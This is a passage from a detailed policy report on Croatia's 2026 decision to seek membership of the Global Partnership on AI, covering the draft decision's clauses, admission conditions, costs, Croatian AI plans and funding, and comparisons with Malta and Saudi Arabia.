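| Romania | 2022 | Yes | No | No |
| Indonesia | 2024 | No | No | No |
| Thailand | 2024 | No | No | No |

Brazil joined GPAI in 2020, more than a year before its OECD talks began, so its entry cannot have been an accession requirement. Argentina joined in November 2022, ten months after its talks opened, but its entry looks like part of GPAI's general expansion. GPAI was still separate from the OECD, and Argentina was not among the five countries that had received accession roadmaps that June. Serbia and Senegal, neither of them an OECD candidate, joined at the same time as Argentina.

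Peru and Romania are more informative because both accepted the AI Recommendation in 2019 but had still not joined GPAI seven years later, after four years of accession talks. The OECD evidently treated adherence to the Recommendation and membership of GPAI as separate steps. The countries that joined GPAI between the merger and July 2026, Malta and Saudi Arabia, were not OECD candidates.

Romania's minister for the economy and digitalisation, Bogdan Ivan, spoke at a GPAI ministerial meeting in Paris in 2025 at France's invitation, according to Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers, heads of state*. Under the concept note, the GPAI Council can invite countries to discuss particular subjects at ministerial level without admitting them. A candidate could therefore show an OECD committee that it was co-operating on AI without becoming a GPAI member, and Ivan's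 speech is not evidence that Romania had applied.

The comparison is limited because the GPAI list contains only countries that have completed the admission procedure, so Bulgaria, Peru or Romania could have had an application under way. A candidate could also put off joining GPAI until the last months before an OECD decision, as Croatia did. A July 2025 Hina report from Dubrovnik grouped Croatia with Romania and Bulgaria as countries doing everything necessary to secure the best possible position. If GPAI membership were a general requirement, Romania and Bulgaria would have had to join at about the same stage as Croatia.

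### A requirement, a request or a useful step

The word "condition" could mean that the OECD Council formally requires GPAI membership, that a committee asked Croatia to apply, or that joining would help Croatia's case.

A formal requirement is the least likely. The Council adopted the roadmap two years before the integrated partnership existed, so the original text cannot have required Croatia to join it. The roadmap could have named the older GPAI, but that would have made OECD entry depend on a separate organisation with its own admissions process. The Council could also have added a requirement after the merger, but no such addition is publicly known, and there is no sign of a rule for all candidates in the records of Peru and Romania.

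GPAI's admission rule is another reason for doubt. Admission requires consensus, so any of the eight GPAI members outside the OECD could hold up Croatia's OECD accession if Croatia had to join GPAI first. Two of the eight, Argentina and Brazil, are OECD candidates themselves. OECD governments, each of which already has a veto in the Council, seem unlikely to want to give one to outsiders. They could avoid the problem by requiring only an application, which is the most the Croatian ministry could do on its own.

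The Digital Policy Committee may more plausibly have suggested that Croatia join GPAI as a good way to act on the AI Recommendation's call for international co-operation. Five committees were not yet satisfied at the beginning of December 2025. If the Digital Policy Committee was one of them, the government would have had a strong incentive to act in January. A committee's recommendation can be almost as compelling as a rule, because the committee can withhold its opinion until it is satisfied. Such a recommendation would also explain why people in Zagreb spoke of a condition when the roadmap contained none. But Plenković did not identify the five committees, and no published recommendation to join GPAI has emerged.

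The available documents are most consistent with GPAI membership helping Croatia's OECD accession without the OECD having required or requested it. Membership would let Croatia show that it takes part in international work on AI, give its officials regular contact with their OECD counterparts, and keep it from becoming the only OECD member outside the partnership. This reading also fits the government's presentation of GPAI as AI policy in its own right. However, Grlić Radman's description of the accession process suggests the benefit is limited. If committees recheck a candidate's laws and practice even where it has formally accepted an instrument, a letter of intent to join GPAI is unlikely to satisfy them on its own.

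The Digital Policy Committee's recommendations to Croatia would be the best evidence of whether Croatia was asked to apply to GPAI or did so voluntarily. An OECD invitation to Bulgaria, Peru or Romania while that country was still outside GPAI would rule out a requirement for all candidates, but a committee could still have asked Croatia in particular to apply.

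## The government decision of January 2026

Damir Habijan, Croatia's minister of justice, public administration and digital transformation, attended a meeting on joining GPAI well before his ministry's proposal reached the government. The ministry's notice about the meeting has no date or place. It was most likely GPAI's ministerial meeting in Paris on 9 February 2025, which the foreign ministers of France, Serbia and Slovakia were due to open, according to the Serbian government. Habijan was in Paris with Prime Minister Andrej Plenković for the AI Action Summit at about that time, according to his ministry's report *Minister Habijan from Paris*. The page numbers of that report and the notice on the ministry's website are only three apart, so the ministry probably published them within days of each other.

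Croatia did not have to be a GPAI member to attend. Outsourcing Today mentions more than 50 ministers from GPAI, OECD and EU countries, and Habijan, like Romania's minister, could have been one of them.

The notice's wording could also fit an earlier date, though this is less likely. In the notice, Habijan supports GPAI's "future vision" and the aim of "harnessing the potential of AI for good and for all". Both phrases also appear in the Indian Press Information Bureau's *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024* (2024), about a meeting in New Delhi that ministers could also join online. But at that meeting the existing members were settling their merger with the OECD, so it does not sound like a meeting "on joining" GPAI. The ministry more probably borrowed the phrases seven months later.

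If the meeting was in Paris, almost a year passed before the ministry asked the government for permission to apply. No public explanation for the delay is known.

### When the government decided

The proposal was item 3 of the government's 139th session, which appears to have taken place on 23 January 2026. That date is on the cover of the draft from Vlada Republike Hrvatske, the Croatian government, but the space for the session date in the decision itself is blank. For another proposal, the cover date and session date match. *Prijedlog odluke o prelasku granice oružanih snaga država saveznica i Oružanih snaga* (2026), on allied troops crossing the border for exercises, has 29 January on its cover and belongs to the 141st session, which the Ministry of Defence's *Government of the Republic of Croatia Approves Participation of the Armed Forces* (2026) confirms was held that day.

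23 January was a Friday, but a photo caption in *Plenković* (Ferenčić, 2026), an article published that day by the broadcaster HRT, refers to "Thursday's cabinet session", so ministers may well have met on 22 January. However, the government meets more than once a week. It had reached its 145th session by 5 February, judging by the cover of its legislative plan for the year, *Prijedlog plana zakonodavnih aktivnosti za 2026. godinu* (Croatian government, 2026). That is four sessions in the week after the 141st. Cormann also presented the OECD's survey to the government on a Friday, 30 January.

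The 139th session was therefore most probably on 23 January. An earlier date is unlikely, because ministers would have been discussing a paper dated the following day. The session cannot have been later than 29 January.

The best evidence that ministers approved the proposal comes from the government's slides for its digital council on 6 February, which state that Croatia "is entering" GPAI. This was premature, because membership depended on other countries, but the government is unlikely to have written it if ministers had rejected or postponed the application two weeks earlier.

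No adopted text has been found, so it is unknown whether ministers changed the draft. The decision takes effect on the day of adoption under its last clause, which does not require publication in the official gazette. This may be why a final version is hard to find.

### What the six clauses do

The first clause consents to Croatia joining GPAI. The second repeats this and adds that Croatia joins as a full member. It also accepts GPAI's values and aims, including the principles of the OECD Recommendation on AI, "in accordance with" the four ministerial declarations from Tokyo, New Delhi and Belgrade.

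Accepting all the declarations together is slightly awkward, because the 2023 promise of an independent GPAI does not fit well with the 2024 merger. GPAI's Belgrade declaration removes most of this difficulty, because in it ministers recalled the merger and built on it. The declarations are political texts, and the draft does not provide for a vote in parliament.

The clause that refers to the Recommendation mentions only its principles, not its recommendations to governments. No clause instructs the ministry to tell the OECD that Croatia formally adheres to the Recommendation. If Croatia had not already adhered, the government would need to adhere separately or treat its consent to GPAI membership as sufficient authority to adhere.

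The third clause authorises the ministry to express Croatia's interest to the OECD Secretariat, send the letter of intent and later fill in the application form. The clause does not specify who would sign the exchange of letters that completes the process, but the general consent in the first two clauses probably covers that step.

The fourth clause makes the ministry the national coordinator for GPAI. The ministry would nominate Croatian experts for the working groups, follow GPAI's international projects, and coordinate between government, universities, industry and civil society. The draft has no criteria for choosing experts and does not require an open call, so the ministry could nominate people it already knows.

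The fifth clause covers funding, and the sixth covers the date of entry into force. One ministry would handle the application, choose the experts and pay the dues, so Croatia's place in GPAI would depend heavily on that ministry.

### How GPAI admits a country

The OECD accepts applications at any time and describes the following procedure:

1. The country emails the Secretariat to express its interest.
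2. After a preliminary examination, it may receive an invitation to apply.
3. It completes an application form and supplies information on how it meets the conditions. The members receive the form exactly as the country submitted it.
4. While the members consider the application, GPAI may invite the country to meetings and activities.
5. The members decide by consensus.
6. The country and the OECD exchange letters, which makes the membership formal.

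None of these steps has a deadline. The Secretariat promises only to tell the applicant about timing as soon as it can. An invitation to apply is not automatic, so a country could in principle send its email and never receive one.

The applicant must pay the €20,000 a year and meet the three conditions: adherence to the Recommendation, the capacity to nominate experts, and an active role in responsible AI grounded in human rights, both at home and internationally. A member has to "meet and sustain" these conditions, so they still apply after admission. The OECD has not published a scoring system or a minimum number of experts. This leaves existing members much room for judgement, and because they decide by consensus, the strictest member's interpretation could matter most.

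The Croatian draft has these steps in a different order. Its third clause allows the ministry to fill in the form only after the evaluation of the letter of intent and "the consensus decision of GPAI's members". On a literal reading, the members would decide on Croatia before seeing the form meant to inform their decision. The draft's explanatory note follows the OECD's order, so the clause is probably a drafting mistake. The clause could instead refer to an informal agreement among members to let Croatia apply, but the OECD does not mention such a step.

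The letter of intent may come from an older procedure, since GPAI's template for one is out of date and the OECD now asks only for an email. The difference is small in practice, because the ministry could attach a letter to an email and the Secretariat offers to guide applicants. But if officials in Zagreb took the clause literally, they would have to ask the government to amend the decision before sending the form.

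Malta, an EU country outside the OECD, completed the same procedure. On 13 February 2026, its economy minister, Silvio Schembri, announced in the ministry's *Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that GPAI had formally accepted the country's application. The GPAI Council did not meet until a week later, so a country can learn the result before a ministerial meeting.

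### What membership would cost

Under the fifth clause, the annual dues come from the ministry's part of the state budget. The amount appears only in the explanatory note, so the government would not have to amend the decision if GPAI raised the dues. The 2024 agreement described €20,000 as the initial rate.

GPAI dues are small for a state and would come to €80,000 for the four years from 2026 to 2029. When the government's digital council met in February, Habijan spoke of investing a further €53 million in the state's Shared Services Centre over the same period, according to the Croatian government. The dues would equal about 0.15% of that amount.

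Besides the dues, each state body whose officials represent Croatia in GPAI or its working groups must pay for their work from its own budget. The draft contains no estimate of this cost and no mention of payment for experts from universities, companies or civil society. Those experts or their employers would presumably have to donate the time unless a ministry funded it.

If GPAI takes up half the time of one official who costs the state €40,000 a year in total, staff time would cost €20,000 a year. Sending two people to both annual Plenary meetings, at €1,500 each per trip, would add €6,000. With dues, the total would be €46,000 a year. This is a rough estimate based on assumed figures, and Croatia could spend much less by joining meetings online and leaving most of the work to others. It would then also get less out of membership, since members gain influence mainly by commenting on drafts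 and supplying experts.

Croatia would also stop owing the dues if it joined the OECD, but it would still pay for staff and experts. Staff and experts are therefore the larger long-term expense, and the draft has no figure for them.

### The official reasons

The explanatory note lists four aims of GPAI: to encourage international cooperation on AI research and policy, to promote ethical, fair and inclusive AI, to support innovation while dealing with risks such as bias and disinformation, and to strengthen AI governance by involving different groups. The Ministry of Justice, Public Administration and Digital Transformation listed similar aims in its notice about Habijan's earlier meeting, so it seems to have reused a general description of GPAI instead of writing a case for Croatian membership.

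As a result, the note contains little that would help a minister decide. It leaves out OECD accession and does not name any project that Croatia wants to join, any gap in Croatian policy that GPAI could fill, or any institution that would benefit.

No remarks by ministers at the session have come to light that could fill this gap. The nearest thing to a personal view from Habijan is his comment to the Croatian broadcaster RTL at the Paris summit that regulation should encourage progress and innovation, not hold them back. The headline of the ministry's report was about Europe's difficulty in competing, but the explanatory note gives more space to ethics, human rights and risk. These concerns are compatible with economic aims, and GPAI's own aims include both, but Habijan's comments suggest that the economic side may have mattered more to him than the note implies. However, he was talking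 about the summit's planned declaration on AI, not GPAI.

The note was also partly out of date. It listed GPAI's main areas of focus as responsible AI, data governance, climate change and pandemic response. Two of GPAI's original working groups covered responsible AI and data governance, and both subjects remain relevant. Climate change fits reasonably well with the environmental work that ministers promised in Belgrade. But pandemic response dates from GPAI's launch during COVID-19 and is not among the main projects in GPAI's summary of its February 2026 meeting.

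The drafters could not have used that summary, because the meeting took place four weeks after the date on the proposal. But they did have the Belgrade declaration, which the draft lists and which covers employment and intellectual property, among other subjects. The note covers neither, although both are likely to interest a Croatian ministry or company more than GPAI's early work on the pandemic.

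The note also describes GPAI as financing research projects against bias. This was more accurate before the merger, and membership is now unlikely to bring Croatian researchers grants. The note also describes GPAI as helping with AI guidelines in developing countries, which is more current because the AI Policy Toolkit serves a similar purpose.

The note's figure of 44 member countries was probably still correct in January, though it too looks outdated. The Maltese economy ministry used the same figure three weeks later when it announced Malta's admission.

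### Public reaction

No Croatian debate about the decision has come to light, nor has any criticism of it by an opposition party, researcher or civil society group. This is weak evidence of support, because few people may have known about the proposal. The cost was low and the application did not change any law. On the date of the proposal, HRT was covering a more contentious invitation, from US President Donald Trump to join the Board of Peace. Ferenčić reported that the Croatian government was considering it and that 19 of the roughly 60 invited countries had signed the board's charter.

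The draft left practical questions open, such as how the ministry would choose experts and whether it would publish their work. These questions would become more pressing if GPAI admitted Croatia, because the ministry would then have to start nominating people.

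## Croatia's AI policy measured against the admission conditions, 2024 to 2026

To admit Croatia, GPAI's members would have to agree that it has adhered to the OECD Recommendation on AI, plays an active part in responsible AI at home and abroad, and can nominate knowledgeable experts. Croatia's case is strongest on experts. Its domestic policy still consists largely of plans, and there is no clear evidence that it has formally adhered to the Recommendation.

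### Has Croatia adhered to the Recommendation?

Croatia had not adhered to the OECD's AI Recommendation by May 2024. It was one of the EU countries missing from the original list of adherents in 2019, along with Bulgaria and Cyprus, according to Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019). In a report to ministers on the Recommendation's first five years, the OECD (2024) named the eight non-members that had adhered by December 2023: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. When ministers revised the text in May 2024, the OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, including the EU. The 38 OECD members, those eight countries and the EU add up to 47, so Croatia cannot have been among them.

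The EU's adherence does not seem to cover Croatia. Malta and Romania are listed separately, so EU countries outside the OECD evidently adhere individually.

It is unclear whether Croatia has adhered to the Recommendation since May 2024. In June 2025 Saudi Arabia became one of ten non-member states to adopt it, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). Eight had adhered earlier, which leaves one unidentified. It could be the EU, if the newspaper counted it as a state, or a country that adhered after May 2024, possibly Croatia. The OECD's overview of the principles still gave the total as 47 in July 2026, the same as before Saudi Arabia adhered, so it does not help identify the tenth. An entry for Croatia in the OECD's list of adherents would settle the matter.

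The draft decision of January 2026 suggests that Croatia had still not adhered. In the explanatory note, the Croatian government set out the condition but did not say that Croatia already met it, which would have strengthened the case for applying. This is weak evidence, because the note contains almost nothing specific to Croatia.

Recent admissions suggest that GPAI applies the adherence condition as written. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, according to the OECD's history of its AI work. Malta had adhered to the Recommendation more than two years earlier, and Saudi Arabia about eight months earlier. India, Senegal and Serbia were GPAI members in December 2023 without being on the list of adherents, but they had joined under the old rules, so Croatia would be unwise to count on the same treatment.

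Formal adherence aside, Croatia's policies are broadly compatible with the Recommendation. As an EU member, it is also subject to binding rules on many of the same matters. The economy ministry published a Croatian translation of OECD guidance on responsible AI (Ministarstvo gospodarstva, 2026). The foreword compares AI's potential effect on society to that of the industrial revolution or the internet, and presents the OECD's approach as a balance between opportunities and harms. The translation makes the guidance easier for Croatian firms and officials to use, but it does not show that Croatia has adhered to the underlying standard.

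The OECD's country note, based on its 2024 survey, contains relatively little about values. The survey was about the EU's AI plan, so the OECD mainly recorded strategies, infrastructure, training and projects. It called Croatia's digital strategy to 2032 and its roadmap of 2030 targets a "robust framework". The indicators it mentions track research capacity, the use of technology, small firms and skills, so they would not show whether someone can challenge an automated decision.

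The note comes closest to identifying a gap in safeguards when it discusses health care. Croatia had no national framework for governing health data and relied on EU standards. It planned ethical and legal frameworks for sensitive uses of AI in health but had not yet drawn them up.

### The national AI plan

Croatia began drafting its National Plan for the Development of AI in 2020 and had not adopted it by late November 2026. The Ministry of Justice, Public Administration and Digital Transformation leads the work, with help from the ministries for the economy, science, labour, agriculture and foreign affairs. Experts from universities, business and civil society have also taken part. The science ministry compiled a database of Croatian research skills and company capacity in AI and space technology to inform the plan.

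In July 2025 Croatia's national contact point added the plan to the OECD's policy database. The government was still working on the text when an OECD analyst last updated the entry on 25 December 2025, according to the OECD's *National Plan for the Development of AI* (2025). The same ministry proposed joining GPAI four weeks later, so it sought permission to apply before Croatia had a national AI plan to show the members.

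On 25 November 2026 Ivan Lakoš, from the justice and digital ministry, told a panel in Zagreb that the plan and its first action plan had been through public consultation and that he expected them to be adopted soon. Poslovni dnevnik's *Hrvatska planira uložiti gotovo milijardu eura u AI*, a report on the panel, lists four areas: skills; infrastructure and access to data; ethical and safe use; and the economy, research and innovation. The action plan runs to the end of 2028 and assigns each measure an organisation, a deadline and funding.

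These details would help an application. GPAI does not require a national AI strategy, but a list of measures with deadlines would let other governments check whether Croatia was keeping its promises. The section on ethical and safe use would also fill the most obvious gap in the OECD's 2024 account.

The government can partly defend the long delay. Its wider digital strategy, adopted in 2022, already covers AI, so Croatia had a policy. A plan finished in 2021 would soon have needed rewriting, because it would have predated the AI Act and the spread of generative AI. But the Act was in force by August 2024, and more than two years later the plan had still not been adopted.

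### Planned money and actual money

Croatia intends to invest €936.1 million in AI by 2032. The first action plan provides €138.9 million for infrastructure and data by the end of 2028, about 15% of the total. If spending began in 2027, the total would average roughly €156 million a year. The figures given at the panel did not separate EU funds, national money and private investment, so it is hard to tell how much new money the Croatian state would provide.

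The main sums were at quite different stages by November 2026. Some of them overlap, so they should not be added together.

| Purpose | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI development to 2032 | €936.1 million | In a plan awaiting adoption |
| Infrastructure and data to the end of 2028 | €138.9 million | In an action plan awaiting adoption |
| Research and development programmes related to AI | €60 million | Planned |
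| Croatian AI factory | €39 million | Planned; funding model under negotiation |
| Share in a European AI gigafactory | €10 million | Promised to a consortium led by Poland |
| BrAIn, a programme for AI in schools | €15 million | Programme period 2023 to 2029 |
| European Digital Innovation Hubs in Croatia | €10 million | First hubs started in 2023 |

The EU uses "AI factory" to mean a centre that combines a supercomputer suited to AI with data, training and support for researchers and companies. Croatia's would join the network run by EuroHPC, the EU body that buys and operates supercomputers with member countries. Hrvoje Meštrić, from the science ministry, told the panel that rising equipment prices meant the €39 million would not be enough.

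Croatia was still negotiating with EuroHPC and the European Commission over how to finance and take part in the factory. The partners would then have to form a consortium and agree on how much of the computing capacity Croatia could use, so Croatian researchers were still some way from getting any computing time there.

The gigafactory is a separate, larger project. Hungary, Slovakia, Czechia and Lithuania were also expected to join the Polish-led consortium, and its call for expressions of interest was open in November. Meštrić said Croatia had committed to contributing €10 million, which is firmer than an item in an unadopted plan but still not a payment.

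The projects in the OECD's country note that are most closely tied to AI have reported budgets totalling about €30 million, about one-thirtieth the size of the plan for 2032. They are BrAIn, the innovation hubs, a €3.27 million project to develop tools for sorting patients by urgency, a €1.34 million competence centre for supercomputing and a €341,000 air-quality system.

That comparison is rough, because Croatia reported no funding figures for many projects, including its two supercomputers. The note also lists larger sums, such as €35 million to upgrade the state's cloud computing and €95.5 million for a computer training programme, but these fund digitalisation in general. The €30 million is a sum of budgets, and no published total shows how much Croatia has actually spent on AI. GPAI's members would learn more from such a total than from the €936.1 million.

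### Schools, public services and the AI Act

Croatia's strongest record is in education. The BrAIn project, launched in 2021, developed an AI curriculum for the last two years of primary school and the second and third years of secondary school, due to start in the 2024/25 school year. The curriculum covers programming, machine learning, data and AI's effects on society. The project also includes research on how technology affects pupils' well-being. In 2024 Croatia introduced guidelines for the ethical use of AI in education, which are listed in the OECD's policy database. They are meant to help teachers and pupils use AI safely and understand how it uses their data.

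However, the number of entries in that database is a poor measure of Croatian activity. One project listed under Croatia is a supercomputing centre for Cyprus.

BrAIn also uses AI in the classroom. One system is a virtual teaching assistant that speaks with pupils and draws on material from teachers and Croatian textbooks. Another uses educational data to adapt each pupil's learning path and give policymakers detailed analysis. The second is a good test of the values in the Recommendation. A pupil steered towards easier work could be at a disadvantage for years, so the parents would need to know that the system was involved and how to contest its advice. The AI Act treats systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, including when schools use the results to guide a pupil's learning, so this system may well fall under the Act's stricter rules.

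Croatia reported no AI projects for the public sector to the OECD in 2024. This understates the state's activity because the OECD listed health and the environment separately. The patient-sorting tools are for a public health service, and the air-quality system uses machine learning to forecast pollution at national measuring stations. But the note contains no AI project in the courts or in general administration, such as benefits or permits. This is awkward for the ministry behind the GPAI application, which is responsible for justice and public administration.

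In criminal law, Croatia has gone further than EU law requires. In September 2025 the government proposed an offence of endangering life and property with an AI system, which would let courts punish individuals. The AI Act relies mainly on fines and orders against organisations.

The AI Act applies directly in Croatia, as in every EU country. It bans some uses of AI, sets duties for high-risk systems and requires disclosure in certain other cases. The European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models, but each country must name authorities to supervise other AI systems on its market and to approve the bodies that assess some high-risk ones. Each country must also provide a regulatory sandbox, alone or with others, where developers can test systems under an authority's supervision.

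Because the Act binds all 27 EU countries, Croatia would earn credit mainly by enforcing it well, with authorities that have enough staff and technical knowledge to investigate a complaint. Neither the OECD's country note nor Poslovni dnevnik's account of the plan names the Croatian authorities or gives their budgets, so these sources can't be used to judge how well Croatia enforces the Act.

### Criticism and the government's answers

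The government defended its approach most clearly in 2024, when it opposed a proposed resolution on AI. In its opinion on the proposal, the government accepted that AI could transform the economy and society but considered the resolution unnecessary because national strategies and EU rules already covered its main points. It cited the AI Act, which the Council of the EU had adopted on 21 May 2024, as the first law of its kind and a possible global standard.

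This is a reasonable answer on basic rights and safety, where a resolution would have added little to a binding law. It is less convincing on national policy, because Croatia had by then been drafting its AI plan for about four years without finishing it. EU law also leaves many choices to national governments, such as how much computing capacity to buy or which public services should use AI.

Trade unions have raised the effects on workers. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, joined Croatian unions, government officials and OECD representatives at a conference in Zagreb on the digital and green transitions. TUAC wants OECD accession to take proper account of workers' views. The Recommendation supports this by calling on governments to prepare for changes at work through dialogue with unions and employers.

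The government can cite its vouchers for training in digital skills, including AI. They are part of a €267 million component of Croatia's recovery plan that also covers other labour-market and social measures. The vouchers help people who need new skills, but do not give workers a say when an employer introduces an AI system to monitor or assess them.

The American Chamber of Commerce in Croatia, by contrast, argues in *Ubrzanje usvajanja umjetne inteligencije u Hrvatskoj* that regulators should have a duty to protect a "right to innovation" alongside fundamental rights. It expects AI to cut costs and improve decisions, and fears that too much attention to risk would deprive people of these benefits. The government seems sympathetic, judging by Habijan's remarks in Paris and the statement Croatia signed in September 2026. Croatian regulators can help a promising company by giving clearer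 advice, deciding cases faster and running a good regulatory sandbox, but they cannot waive its duties under the AI Act.

Ivan Marić, who heads the University of Zagreb's computing centre, made the most practical complaint. He told the November panel that Croatia had acquired its main computing resources, Supek and Vrančić, in 2023 and now needed to upgrade them. He expects the government's planned AI factory to provide new capacity for science, business and the public sector, but researchers will have to use the older machines until it is built.

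### The statement signed in New York

Croatia signed in New York a joint statement on AI opportunities in September 2026. The foreign ministry announced the signing on 23 September, according to Novi list's *Hrvatska potpisala izjavu o prilikama u AI-ju, inicijativu predvođenu SAD-om* (2026). The United States leads the initiative, which is for countries that support secure supply chains and regulation that encourages growth and innovation.

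The statement is connected to Pax Silica, an American programme begun in late 2025 to secure the minerals, chips and other supplies that AI needs. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that 35 economies signed a statement at the programme's June 2026 summit, while Pax Silica had 24 member countries plus the EU and Taiwan. A country can therefore sign the statement without joining Pax Silica, and Novi list reports only that Croatia signed.

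The text from June is the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Japan's foreign ministry has published. Croatia almost certainly signed the same text, because the title and the description match. The signatories set themselves three priorities:

- They support regulation that promotes investment and lets companies test and deploy "secure and trusted" AI.
- They plan joint work on energy, critical minerals, skilled labour and semiconductors, and may export AI technology together.
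- They want more private investment across borders, more data centres and wider access to computing power.

MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises this as a commitment to pro-growth policies "over strict regulations". That probably reflects the American government's intention, but it goes further than the text, which does not commit signatories to repealing or avoiding any particular rule.

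Much of the statement is compatible with the OECD Recommendation, which also asks governments to encourage innovation, investment, competition and controlled testing. But the signatories mention only the rule of law, fair competition and trusted technology, and leave out human rights, privacy, transparency, accountability and a person's ability to contest a decision. These are central to the Recommendation and therefore to GPAI.

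The two texts do not conflict directly, and neither is legally binding. A government could follow both by helping a Croatian start-up test and sell a recruitment tool while making sure that rejected applicants could find out why and object. The texts would support different decisions if the start-up asked to be exempt from giving explanations because they were too expensive. The AI Act limits Croatia's choice in that case, because it treats recruitment systems as high-risk and a political statement cannot override it.

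Signing the statement is unlikely to harm Croatia's application to GPAI, since the United States is a founding member of GPAI and the EU belongs to Pax Silica. But the statement is weak evidence that Croatia meets the condition of a proactive role in responsible AI "grounded in human rights". It shows that Croatia takes part in international AI initiatives, mainly those concerned with industry and supply chains. Critics quoted by Bean consider Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States, although Bean sees it as well placed to organise co-operation.

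Croatia's work with EuroHPC and the Polish-led consortium also emphasizes building capacity. Croatia could show a more active role in responsible AI by leading a GPAI project on a subject such as AI in schools, where it already has a programme and guidelines to share.

### Whom could Croatia nominate?

Croatia should have little trouble finding suitable experts, who could come from several research centres described in the OECD's country note. The University of Rijeka opened an interdisciplinary Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in 2020. The University of Zagreb's AI centre covers machine learning, language processing, computer vision, robotics and biomedical applications, and works with industry. A separate centre in Zagreb specialises in industrial and medical robots. The Ruđer Bošković Institute coordinates AI4Health.Cro, a group of 15 research, health and business partners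 that started in 2023 with €2.9 million for three years.

The private sector is harder to measure. The Croatian Artificial Intelligence Association, CroAI, has more than 300 members, but they include universities and individual enthusiasts as well as companies, so this is not the number of AI firms in Croatia. The association gives the ministry a simple way to reach people outside government and universities.

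Croatia also has people who run large computing systems. The Supek supercomputer can perform up to 1.25 quadrillion calculations a second, about five times the peak of Rijeka's older Bura supercomputer. Vrančić, a cloud platform for researchers, has 11,520 processor cores but only 16 graphics processors, the chips most useful for training AI models. These systems suit university research much better than developing the largest models. Their operators could still contribute to GPAI's work on measuring computing capacity, particularly on how smaller countries share machines.

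Agriculture is one of GPAI's current subjects, but it is a less obvious match for Croatia, which reported no AI projects in farming, forestry or rural development to the OECD. Health, robotics, education and computing would be better fields for its first nominations. Meštrić's interest in a large Croatian language model suggests another field, because many GPAI members have languages with relatively little training data.

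Experience in international groups would strengthen the case, but the draft decision does not name any candidates or mention Croatians who already advise the OECD or the EU on AI. The ministry could start with the science ministry's database of AI researchers and companies to look beyond people its officials already know.

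## What followed, February to December 2026

No public record shows whether Croatia sent its letter of intent. The January draft would have let the Ministry of Justice, Public Administration and Digital Transformation send it at once, but searches of Croatian and English-language news found no report that it did, that Croatia was invited to fill in the application form, or that the GPAI Plenary made a decision.

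The last firm information on membership is the OECD's list from early July 2026, which had 46 countries and the EU but not Croatia. In September the OECD still gave the total as 46. Croatia is therefore unlikely to have joined before the autumn, although the OECD may not update the figure immediately.

The lack of news is stronger evidence that Croatia was not admitted than that it did not apply. Malta and Saudi Arabia both announced in February 2026 that they had joined, but neither said when it had applied. Croatia could likewise have had an application under way for months without publicity. The ministry would probably have announced an admission, since it reports on much smaller matters, such as the minister's conference appearances.

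The ministry also had little reason not to send the letter. Writing to the OECD is easy, and the government had told its digital council in early February that Croatia was entering GPAI. It seems more likely that the ministry applied and was still waiting for a reply than that it never applied.

Two things could have slowed an application. The OECD examines a country's expression of interest before inviting it to fill in the form, and it may have asked at that stage whether Croatia had adhered to the Recommendation on AI. Officials in Zagreb may also have been unsure how to follow the oddly ordered steps in the draft's third clause. No direct evidence supports either explanation.

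### Malta and Saudi Arabia join

The GPAI Council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside the AI Impact Summit hosted by India. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, and Bae Kyunghoon, South Korea's deputy prime minister, co-chaired the Council meeting. As in 2025, when Serbia and Slovakia were to share the chair, one co-chair came from an OECD member country and the other from a non-member.

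According to GPAI's summary, the ministers welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as new members and noted "increasing interest" in joining from countries around the world. The summary does not name these countries. Croatia could have been one of them, but organisations often make such remarks, and this one is not evidence that Croatia had applied.

Malta's application took about 19 months at most, because the current procedure dates from the merger of July 2024 and Malta announced its acceptance on 13 February 2026. Saudi Arabia adhered to the Recommendation in June 2025 and joined about eight months later. If it approached GPAI only after adhering, its admission took about eight months at most, but it may have approached GPAI earlier.

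Croatia was not obviously late by either measure. If the ministry wrote to the OECD in the last week of January, eight months would have ended in late September, after the OECD's last known count, and nineteen months would end in August 2027. By early December, the OECD would have had the letter for a little over ten months, which is long for a small administrative matter but within the range suggested by Malta's case.

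### What the new members hoped to gain

Malta is the better comparison for Croatia because it is a small EU country outside the OECD and is subject to the AI Act. In the ministry's announcement, Malta's Minister for the Economy, Enterprise and Strategic Projects, Silvio Schembri, said that membership would give Malta access to international expertise and a part in shaping the future of AI. He also expected it to help start-ups and bring "tangible benefits for citizens", but did not say what these would be.

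The announcement credits the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, a public body that deals with the governance of new technologies, for what Malta brought to GPAI. Its chief executive, Kenneth Brincat, wanted to contribute Maltese expertise and use what other countries had learned to improve Malta's own rules. Croatia's explanatory note contains no comparable details.

Malta's entry also left only four EU countries outside GPAI: Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus and Romania. All of them except Cyprus are OECD candidates.

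Saudi Arabia had broader ambitions for its membership. Abdullah Alghamdi, the president of its data and AI authority, announced at the New Delhi summit that Saudi Arabia was the first Arab country to join. According to Saudi Gazette (2026), he expected the partnership to extend AI risk monitoring to the Middle East and reinforce the Riyadh Charter on AI, which addresses the technology's ethical development. The newspaper also expected membership to attract foreign investment and give Saudi Arabia influence over international standards.

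A member could plausibly make the OECD's incident monitor more complete by helping it cover more Arabic-language news, since the monitor relies on media reports. The claim about investment is harder to believe, because GPAI has no power over companies or markets, and an investor choosing where to build a data centre would care far more about energy, chips and local law. By December 2026 neither country had been a member for a year, so it was too early to tell whether either had gained much from membership.

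### How strictly does GPAI apply its conditions?

Saudi Arabia's admission raises a question about the second condition, which requires a proactive role in advancing responsible AI "grounded in human rights", at home as well as abroad. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy whose courts have imposed long prison sentences for criticising the government on social media. Admission requires consensus, so no existing member blocked the application, although many are democracies that have criticised Saudi Arabia's human rights record.

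The members have not published their reasons. They may have considered only a country's AI policy and not its wider human rights record. Saudi Arabia had submitted more than 60 policies to the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, the third-highest number in the world, according to Saudi Gazette. That number reflects how active the country is on AI policy and how willing it is to report that activity, but it is weak evidence of how the policies affect people's rights.

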